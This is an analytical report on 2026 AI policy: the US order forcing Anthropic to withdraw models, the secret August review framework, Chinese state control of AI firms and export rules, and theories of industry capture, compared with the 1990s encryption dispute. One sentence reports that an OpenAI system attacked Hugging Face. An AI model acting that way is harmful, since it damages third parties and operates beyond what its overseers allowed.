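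The signed order of June 2 said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, a developer needed a license. This did not contradict the order, because the disclaimer limits only that section and the order leaves departments' existing powers under other laws intact. The companies worried about licensing had been arguing over the order, when the power to require a license lay in those other laws. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the letter created a "de-facto licensing regime".

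### How the models came back

Officials gave different accounts of whether the order reflected a general safety threshold or a reaction to one company's behavior. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defenses were ready. Another said the directive was particular to Anthropic's response and unlikely to extend to other companies, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

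Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, but the talks stalled within a day. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer can build such safeguards today. If they are right, the final settlement must have required something less.

On June 26 a second letter let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked on its "alignment" with American interests. His letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarizes, says that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, address them proactively, and cooperate with the government, including on standards for assessing the security of AI models. Anthropic had already said it monitored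 Fable for successful attacks, so the promise to look for risks may have required little new work.

The June 12 letter may have had a larger effect on OpenAI. On June 26, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, and said it would release it first to a small group of partners whose names the government had, at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step". It agreed to the request even though officials cited no legal power to require it.

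OpenAI's change to its release plans comes closer to enlistment than the Pentagon contracts did. The government had a security aim, and the phrase "at the government's request" suggests that OpenAI would otherwise have acted differently. But OpenAI had already limited access to an earlier model with strong hacking skills, so it might have started with a small group anyway. It is also plausible that fear played a part, because the announcement came two weeks after the shutdown of Fable, but nobody at OpenAI has said so.

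### The August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). On August 3 the White House said the agencies had met the deadline, but it wouldn't say what the framework contained. The next day, officials went through the finished version with companies, and those present agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported.

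*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

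Excluding open models is odd if the aim is restraint. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. No one can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a review before release would be more valuable there. The June order referred to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones, so the framework is narrower than the order required. The public record doesn't establish the reason for the exclusion. Officials may want American open models to compete with the cheap Chinese ones that many companies already use, or developers of open models may have asked for the exemption.

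Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large developers because they have read the rules and their smaller rivals haven't. This is plausible for a closed lab that is nearing the threshold but can't see where it is. It is less convincing for developers of open models, who mostly didn't get the preview but don't face the review either. The large developers got to edit rules that apply mainly to themselves, which is a standard route to capture, but nobody can tell which edits officials accepted without seeing the drafts.

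Opponents of the secrecy have made little progress. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text on August 7 and then sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says that new models are now going through the review. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the government's first response as 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. A coalition of groups from the left and right also asked for the text to be published. Semafor reports that pressure grew after an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

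By October the essential terms were still secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Publishing the criteria would also at least partly address Stan's complaint, since a small company could then find out how to qualify.

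### Why May and June came out differently

The administration's explanation is fairly coherent on paper. The order's stated purpose is to keep the American lead while defending the country's networks, and *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gives the same reasons. On this view, developers normally cooperate by choice, and the government uses its legal powers only when a developer creates a specific threat. Sacks took roughly this position in June. He had opposed a voluntary review for everyone, but he supported the compulsory order against Anthropic and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

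The timing weakens this explanation. Officials knew Fable was coming and had weeks to object. They acted three days after the launch, when a chief executive happened to mention a problem on a call about something else, and then gave the company 90 minutes.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned about something like this on May 26. They argued that killing a modest, orderly review would not keep the government out of AI, and that when a threat arrived, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. They also argued that policy depends on whoever spoke to Trump last, and that this administration would accept nothing stronger than voluntary measures. The White House did improvise, but they were wrong about voluntary measures, since the June 12 order was compulsory.

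But the cancelled ceremony probably didn't cause that improvisation. If Trump had signed the order on May 21, the agencies would have had until July 20 to design the review, and Fable would still have come out before the review existed. Even a finished review might not have helped, because the order doesn't specify what happens if the government and a developer disagree on the last day. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes this objection, and suggests that a developer could legally release its model anyway but would fear retaliation.

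The Brennan Center also thinks the government has weakened the agencies that would have to do the testing. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The events of June fit this view. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet the finding that worried officials came from Amazon. If the government depends on companies to identify dangerous models, it can still give a developer orders, but other companies may influence when it does.

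None of the simpler explanations fits the whole sequence. If the industry had captured the policy, it is hard to explain Lutnick's letter, which shut down a leading product of a company valued at $965 billion and alarmed developers generally. If the government were steadily enlisting the companies, it wouldn't have dropped its own order because of a few phone calls. Dean Ball, a former adviser to this administration, pointed out that the same government was willing to sell advanced chips to China but unwilling to let British users have Fable. He couldn't tell whether officials were attacking Anthropic in particular or were extreme hawks on security.

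A government without a settled process would produce this kind of record. That explanation can fit almost any outcome, so it needs a prediction that can be tested. It implies that similar models will get different treatment depending on who made them and who called. Some evidence supports this. Officials restricted Mythos more tightly than GPT-5.5 when the two were almost equally capable, and Anthropic got a legal order in June, while OpenAI got a request. But Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were newer than GPT-5.5 and may have been more dangerous, and officials had no need to compel OpenAI because it did what they asked.

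Access to Trump and his senior officials predicts the results better than the division between industry and government. In May, Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg could reach him directly, and they got the delay they wanted even though the Treasury Secretary and two leading labs opposed it. In June, Amazon and others reached senior officials before Anthropic understood it had a problem. Amodei spent the following weekend on the phone without success. Anthropic lost both times, supporting a mild form of restraint in May and opposing a severe one in June.

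The August framework should make this pattern easier to test. If the next several models with strong hacking skills go through the same steps in about the same time, whoever built them, the disorder of May and June happened mostly because the government had no procedure in place. The release dates are public, but only officials and the companies involved can see whether the steps were the same.

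## How the Chinese state directs its AI companies

American officials improvised in May and June partly because they had no established procedure for dangerous models. The Chinese government has more procedures and faces fewer obstacles, since no opposition party can win the legislature and judges don't overrule the leadership on security. If enlistment is a matter of degree, it should be easiest to see in China.

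Disagreements between AI companies and the state are harder to observe in China than in the United States. An American company that dislikes an order can sue or complain to reporters. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant, a payments company, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Founders who remember this may give way before a disagreement becomes public, so China has few cases of open conflict.

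### Party branches, money and permits

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires companies to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, party committees take part in major decisions and help choose managers. A branch's role in a private AI lab is much less clear. It might pass instructions along, or mostly hold study sessions. The existence of a branch doesn't prove that the party controls the lab, and there is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a branch changing what a lab built.

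State investment is easier to trace. In March 2025 the startup Zhipu, now called Z.ai, raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. The national government has also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund with robotics as a key target, and hopes to attract much of that sum from local governments and private investors, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). Private money still matters a great deal. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

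Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The regulator has since added rules for particular products. In the summer of 2026, some major platforms suspended role-play agents that imitate people while checking whether the agents complied with new requirements (IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Assuming the platforms would rather have kept the feature, the government imposed restraint that the companies didn't want.

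But the permits leave a large gap. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that the 2023 rules exempt research and services for use inside an organization. A lab can therefore train a model with dangerous hacking skills and let its own staff use it without this permit. In April 2026 ten agencies issued measures on the ethics of AI research, but these build on a system in which institutions mainly review themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A general AI law has been on the legislature's work plans for two years, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has been published.

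### The Manus takeover and limits on travel

The clearest case of state direction involves Manus, a company with Chinese roots that moved to Singapore and makes an AI agent that can write apps and do market research. At the end of 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced on January 8, 2026 that it would assess the deal (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026)). During the review, Manus executives reportedly could not leave China (The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026)).

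On April 27 China's state planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to undo it. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reports that the agency's one-line statement didn't name Meta. The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou thinks the decision is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021 (Zhou 2026, in *The Meta-Manus deal*). In August Manus said it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

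The Manus case nearly meets the standard of proof for enlistment. The government probably had a strategic aim of keeping advanced technology out of American hands, and Manus had already agreed to join a foreign company. But the government's order only stopped that deal. It did not put Manus to work for the state, and no state firm took it over.

The travel limits probably mattered as much as the legal order, because an agency in Beijing has little power over a Singapore company whose founders are abroad. In an earlier case, The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The government has since made it riskier to move a company or its technology out of China. A new regulation on outbound investment brings broad security reviews and penalties that can fall on individuals, according to *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes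 Deal Risk*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Freshfields.

### Whose chips to buy

In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop testing an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market and to cancel their orders. The companies had wanted the chip enough to order it, so the government prevailed over them in a case where their interests conflicted.

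The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model. The problems delayed the release. State direction unintentionally slowed a leading lab, for reasons unrelated to safety.

According to Chan's figures, Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. Official guidance doesn't account for all of this change, because American export controls kept Nvidia's better chips out of China during the same years.

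### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalog of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. The draft would add 40 items, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would require a license.

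The AI items cover three areas, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV:

- **Data.** Companies could not export large models trained on China's "core data", and would need a license for models trained on "important data", whatever the model's size.
- **Sensitive uses.** The ban would include AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or key information infrastructure.
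- **Computing power.** The list includes technology for computing clusters and for designing AI chips that pack several components closely together.

The data rules apply to models based on their training data, not their capabilities. Taking a weak model trained on sensitive records out of the country would require permission, while taking out a far more dangerous one trained on the public internet might not, at least under these rules. The ministry did give misuse as one of its reasons, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

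The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Companies that want to publish a new open model or run their own computing centers abroad would get simplified licensing.

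Beijing took comments on the draft until November 15, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day it appeared. Without this interim requirement, a lab could have permanently exempted its best model by publishing it during the comment period. Within a week, the CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another large developer, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Either the procedure is light or officials rushed two well-known companies through it to reassure foreign customers. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing wants everyone to know that it can cut off the supply of models, though it isn't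 doing so.

The closest American measure is the letter that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. The letter was in some respects harsher than the Chinese measure.

| | American letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | One company | Every exporter of the listed technologies |
| Foreigners using a model over the internet | Counts as an export | Excluded |
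| Warning | In force on arrival | A month for comments, with registration at once |
| Reason given | None in the letter | Data security, misuse and other security risks |
| How long it lasts | 18 days, as it turned out | Until the ministries revise the catalog again |

The second row matters most to companies that sell access to closed models. China's ministries had a commercial reason to leave such access out of the draft, since Chinese developers are trying to win customers abroad. However, the draft would restrict the release of some new open models, while the American review framework of August does not cover open models.

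### What the companies got

The October draft was milder than some of the options officials had considered. From June 2026, the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tight controls would slow innovation and cause Chinese firms to lose their foreign users (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). The October draft exempted most of what those firms do abroad.

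The companies asked for weaker rules and got something close to what they wanted. Many people would call this capture if it had happened in Washington, but part of the Chinese state already wanted the same thing. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces official support for open development back to a 2015 strategy, and quotes President Xi Jinping calling on the world in 2026 to "encourage open-source development". A commerce official who wanted to keep the best models closed had to argue against Xi's public position, so the companies may have succeeded because they had the stronger ally.

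State support also does not explain why companies release open models in the first place. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied code projects related to language models in order to work on them. Around major American policy events, such as new chip controls, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in projects associated with China and by 0.012 in those associated with the United States. These increases are small and show only a correlation, but they are consistent with developers turning to open tools because foreign technology had become unreliable, which they could do without an order from Beijing.

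The companies' efforts to get foreign chips are less well documented. In late 2025, officials reportedly asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many of Nvidia's H200 chips they needed, and in January 2026 reportedly approved some purchases. This suggests that companies could sometimes persuade officials, but they gained little, since Nvidia's H200 sales in China stayed tiny.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, gives the most detailed account of how companies take part in rulemaking. In a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he examined China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and traced their terms and requirements to the people who proposed them. In a 2024 Carnegie paper, he found that party leaders' long-standing worry about online content prompted the first two sets of rules. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy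 researchers at technology companies then did much of the work of turning that worry into regulations.

The exemption for research and in-house use fits Sheehan's account, because regulators added it after publishing a stricter draft of the generative AI rules for comment. The law professor Angela Zhang explains such leniency differently in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that these rules give the Chinese public little protection and serve largely to signal that the state supports the industry. If Zhang is right, companies didn't need to overcome a strict regulator, because the government wanted them to grow. Both explanations concern rules for consumer services, and company researchers may have much less say over military uses or exports.

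### Whether China is racing toward general AI

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and aren't trying to achieve AGI. National plans since 2017 support this, including the recent "AI Plus" initiative to put AI into existing industries. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, which isn't the government's stated priority. If the state had total control, the companies would presumably have dropped this goal or the plans would have adopted it.

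The distribution of computing power also supports Chan. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and several startups each train their own models and compete with each other for scarce chips. A government that was short of chips and wanted AGI first would probably collect them in one place. Beijing wants a national network of data centers, but mainly so that they can sell spare capacity. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four biggest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, roughly nine times as much.

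Other analysts see a state-led drive for dominance. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commission member who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of the research group CSET make a more substantial argument, based on state-backed institutes that openly pursue AGI, often by methods other than large language models. Anyone who looks only at DeepSeek and its rivals would miss these projects.

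China's chip program can be used to argue either that Beijing is prioritizing AGI or that it isn't. Chan himself describes the program as "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against American controls. This shows that Beijing can concentrate resources on a technology it considers essential, so the lack of a similar public effort to build AGI suggests that AGI isn't the priority. But a government that did want AGI would start with chips, because they are what Chinese labs lack most.

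The publicly available evidence favors Chan's view, but his claim is narrower than it may sound. A government can seek military and industrial dominance through AI without aiming at AGI, and Chan says that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense. Beijing's priorities could also change faster than its five-year plans. An order to give one lab most of the chips, or a decision to keep the best models in China, would be a good sign of such a change. Officials discussed restricting the models in the summer of 2026, but the October draft did not go that far.

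### American measures that resemble Chinese ones

Several American actions in 2026 look more like Chinese practice than like the policy of a year or two earlier.

| American action | Chinese counterpart | How close |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for two Anthropic models | October export controls | Close, and stricter on access over the internet |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Telling companies not to buy an Nvidia chip | Close in method, but a court struck it down |
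| Review of new models under the August framework | Security assessment of public AI services | Partial, since the American review is formally voluntary and concerns hacking |
| Trump's part in Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia | The party's say over managers of state companies | Loose, since Nvidia's directors may have wanted Huang back |

The United States has no counterpart to party branches or to holding researchers' passports. Under the June letter, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its newest models, but they could still travel or change jobs. The ban on the Manus deal, by contrast, is fairly ordinary, since the United States has reviewed foreign takeovers on security grounds for decades.

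Courts are the largest difference between the Chinese and American systems, though a smaller one than Americans might expect. Under Chinese law, a security review decision on a foreign investment is final, and Manus received a one-line explanation. American judges wrote two long rulings and a dissent on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, but the company obeyed the June order without suing. American courts also have very little power to review a president's decision on a foreign takeover. They protect a company best when the dispute is slow and the government has to give reasons.

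American companies can use elections to resist the government as well as to buy influence, but Chinese companies cannot. Alibaba can only try to persuade officials, so its influence depends on whether they want the same things it does.

Private capital gives American labs some independence too. Chan lists limited capital among the main constraints on Chinese startups, so the state's money is more valuable to them. An American lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors doesn't need a city government's fund. DeepSeek's reported $15 billion from two private companies suggests this difference may be shrinking for the most successful Chinese labs.

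No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused to allow its country's military a particular use of its models, as Anthropic did with the US military. Such a refusal would be mostly symbolic for developers of open models, because the military can download the models like anyone else.

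## Explanations that combine the two readings

Chinese labs won broad exemptions from ministries that could have refused them, and Nvidia got licenses from an administration that then charged for the sales. These results are hard to explain if one side is always in charge. Several writers have proposed mechanisms that would let companies win some disputes and governments win others. Such proposals are easy to agree with, so it matters what each one rules out.

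### Exchange

A state and a company may each have something the other lacks, and if they trade, neither needs to dominate the other. The state can grant legal permission, buy in large quantities and put pressure on foreign governments, while the company has the models and the engineers who understand them.

*America Inc.?* (2014), by the political scientist Linda Weiss, is the fullest history of this relationship in the United States. It attributes the country's major inventions to its national security state, a network of agencies, programs and part-public ventures that grew up around permanent readiness for war. A review in Australian Outlook stresses that this network extends well beyond the arms industry into ordinary commerce. IBM developed its computing skills partly by working on an air defense system, and a CIA-funded venture fund supported research behind Google Earth. Agencies often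 helped develop commercial products so that they could later buy them off the shelf for less. Weiss calls this arrangement "governed interdependence", in which the companies make money but the state sets the direction in its pursuit of technological supremacy.

The state has less to offer AI companies than it had to offer IBM. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest because the first excludes military research. Since the labs can find money elsewhere, the government's main leverage is now its power to grant or withhold permission.

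Rolf and Schindler (2023), in *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism*, apply a similar idea to platforms, meaning companies such as Google or Alibaba whose software other people depend on to trade and communicate. They argue that the United States and China increasingly direct these companies toward national geopolitical and economic goals, and that the companies get contracts and protection from foreign regulators in return. The law professor Anu Bradford (2026) likewise writes that technology companies pursue profit for their shareholders but have also become key actors for governments that want growth and geopolitical security.

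Rolf and Schindler have since acknowledged that states and platforms sometimes clash, but they treat these clashes as minor, even though such cases could provide the best test of the theory.

The exchange account predicts that in a dispute, whichever side would lose less by walking away should get the better terms. Evidence against it would include companies with good alternatives repeatedly accepting bad terms, or the state repeatedly taking things and giving nothing back. Nvidia's negotiation over its H20 chip, from 20% of revenue down to 15%, fits the account well. The June 2026 letter that made Anthropic withdraw two models fits badly, because the government's main offer was to lift a restriction it had just imposed. If that counts as an exchange, so does a robber's offer to spare his victim, and the account can't be used to distinguish capture from enlistment.

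### Factions

Another possibility is that industry and government are each divided, with rival companies allied to rival officials and each alliance trying to defeat the other. The same decision can then be capture from one company's point of view and coercion from another's. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would be an example if the companies that phoned officials beforehand wanted its models withdrawn, but nobody has shown that they did.

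In 1988 the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed a general theory of this type, in which officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share beliefs form coalitions that work together for a decade or more. Policy changes when the balance between coalitions shifts, often after an outside event such as an election. Wu adds in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in the United States and China exploit differences between central and local authorities. OpenAI, for example, asked Washington to shield it from state laws.

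Alliances in AI policy seem much less stable than Sabatier's coalitions. In late 2025 Amazon and Anthropic both supported a Senate proposal on chips that Nvidia opposed. About six months later, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about a flaw in Anthropic's model. David Sacks opposed a voluntary review of new models in May 2026 and supported a compulsory order against Anthropic in June. These look like alliances over single issues, which are harder to predict than coalitions built on shared beliefs.

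The account would be hard to defend if companies regularly beat the government without any official on their side. Palantir's successful 2016 lawsuit against the Army isn't such a case, because Army units in Afghanistan and Iraq had repeatedly asked for its software before it sued. To keep the account testable, only someone who took the company's side before the decision, for their own reasons, can count as an ally. If a judge who ruled for a company also counted, no company could ever win without an ally, because some official has to make every decision.

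### A shared outlook

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the leaders of American corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch had become a single social group. They came from similar backgrounds and moved between these institutions, so they tended to see problems alike. Mills didn't think they needed to conspire. A general who expects to join a company's board, and whose friends already sit on such boards, may sincerely come to believe that what helps the company helps the country. When Robert Dahl complained in 1958 that theories of a ruling elite were untested, he was partly criticizing Mills.

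The law professor James Kwak made the idea more precise in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book. He calls it cultural capture, and suggests regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. His main example is American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Kwak's mechanism doesn't require anyone to intend the result, so it can operate without meeting Carpenter and Moss's own standard for capture.

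Officials and companies have plenty of the necessary contact in AI policy, and some technology executives are also Army Reserve officers. But contact doesn't show that anyone's views changed, and an official who agrees with a company may have heard a good argument. Better evidence would be that officials with equal knowledge and stakes held different views depending on whom they knew.

AI leaders belong to the same circle but often split as soon as their interests diverge, which is evidence against a shared outlook. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the May 2026 review that OpenAI and Anthropic favored, although the leaders of the four companies have known each other and hired from each other for years. Still, they all seem to agree that the United States should lead in AI. Mills and Kwak may therefore explain why some proposals never come up, but they are much less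 helpful in explaining who wins an open dispute.

### Reversal over time

Companies' own arguments may also lead the state to enlist them. They first sell their technology as vital to national security, because that brings contracts and discourages regulation. Officials eventually believe them and treat the technology as too important to leave in private hands.

ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), an essay from a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, covers the second half of this sequence. It argues that regulatory capture has reversed, so that now "the state captures firms whose technology has become critical", which is what this report calls enlistment. According to the essay, AI companies have real autonomy in ordinary times but lose it once officials decide that national security is at stake. Democracies and China then reach similar results, it argues, Washington through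 procurement and security designations and Beijing through law and ownership.

Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* explains why officials' attitudes might change at that point. A supplier's ethical conditions are an inconvenience when its product is merely useful, but a supplier that might suspend its support is a weakness when the military depends on the product in a crisis. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution described the risk to companies in March 2026, warning that officials could partly nationalize an AI company or "ruin your company and burn it to the ground" (GZERO Media, 2026).

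In the essay's most likely scenario, as of late May 2026, the other labs would follow OpenAI in accepting broad government use. According to the essay, this didn't depend on any government winning a lawsuit or passing a law, which makes the forecast rather hard to refute. The essay also attributes the compliance of Anthropic's rivals to Anthropic's punishment, but xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms before then.

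The order of events is a better test. If the state treated a technology as strategic before companies promoted it that way, the companies can't have started the process. This is a serious problem for the capture reading of AI policy, because the Reagan administration was already funding the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s. A weaker version of that reading may still be true, in which officials already cared about AI and the companies persuaded them that their particular models were decisive.

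### Bremmer's technopolar world

The political scientist Ian Bremmer began from nearly the opposite position. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), he argued that a few very large technology companies were taking control over societies, economies and even national security away from states. He called this a technopolar order, in which companies are centers of power just as great powers are. He saw three possible futures: companies might break free of states in a global digital economy, states might divide the internet among themselves, or companies might replace states altogether.

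None of these happened. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) revised his view, describing a world divided between a China that controls its companies and a United States whose companies increasingly shape policy. He argued that technologists who once hoped to escape the state had decided to take it over, partly because AI and other new industries need government support to grow. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then received sweeping powers over federal agencies. "For now, the capture is real", Bremmer wrote, though he warned that the partnership might fray. It did within weeks, when Musk left the government and quarreled publicly with Trump.

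In May 2025 one writer concluded that companies had captured the American state, and a year later another concluded the opposite. Each probably generalized from the most dramatic case at the time, though the balance of power may have shifted that quickly.

Bremmer's best evidence of sovereign-like power is Musk's refusal to extend Starlink satellite service to Russian-occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian attack, even after the Pentagon intervened. Musk could refuse because SpaceX operated the satellites, whereas Anthropic can't switch off a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has already installed. This power therefore seems to depend on a company keeping control of its product after delivery, and even then a government may control the company. In June 2026 Anthropic took its models offline within five hours of receiving a letter, although Bremmer had thought AI was advancing too fast for any government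 to rein in the companies.

### The fight over encryption

The 1990s dispute over encryption is a good case for comparing these accounts, because the two sides wanted different things and the result is known. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a license to export strong ones. The rules also weakened encryption at home, because American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and building a stronger version for domestic customers was expensive.

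In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls. But under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would store a spare key to each chip and release it to police who had a court order.

| Issue | What security officials wanted | What software companies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare keys | Access to strong encryption | No obstacle to foreign sales | Escrow dropped around late 1997 |
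| Exports | Limits on key length | Freedom to sell | Mostly free from January 2000 |
| Sales to foreign governments | Case-by-case control | Freedom to sell | Government kept control |

Key length was the main subject of bargaining. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and so were not neutral, describe a 1992 deal that eased exports of products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same machine 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, which is roughly 5,500 years. (Intelligence agencies had much better machines.)

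In October 1996 the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery", a version of escrow in which private firms would hold the spare keys. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, and more than forty others joined. But in September 1998 the administration dropped the condition. A year later Vice President Al Gore announced that export rules would mostly stop depending on key length. Companies and privacy groups complained about the draft rules, and the Commerce Department loosened them further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

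Companies had clearly won the main dispute. But the government still reviewed products before export and could block sales to foreign militaries (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001). It had also won a 1994 law that made phone companies build wiretapping capability into their networks.

The companies' victory wasn't necessarily capture, because the change in policy may also have served the public interest. Congress had asked the National Research Council to study encryption, and in 1996 its panel concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the disadvantages.

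Historians disagree about what defeated key escrow. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven people who took part in the escrow debate or followed it closely. They conclude that the most likely cause was the industry's warning that foreigners wouldn't buy products to which Washington held a key. The interviewees were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and none was from Microsoft, which led the lobbying. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, give more credit to a broad coalition of companies, privacy advocates and technical experts. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, took a position between the two, telling Jarvis and Martin that privacy groups are far less formidable without Silicon Valley.

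An exchange between the government and the companies best explains the direction of events. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled that everyone understood escrow wouldn't work unless the companies wanted it to. The companies' cooperation became more valuable as the internet grew, and their alternative was to combine their software with encryption from foreign suppliers. The government also wanted to buy secure commercial software for its own use, and companies had little reason to make it if they couldn't export it. Export limits loosened as this account predicts, from 40-bit keys in 1992 to 56-bit keys with conditions in 1996, 56-bit keys without conditions in 1998, and almost no limit in 2000.

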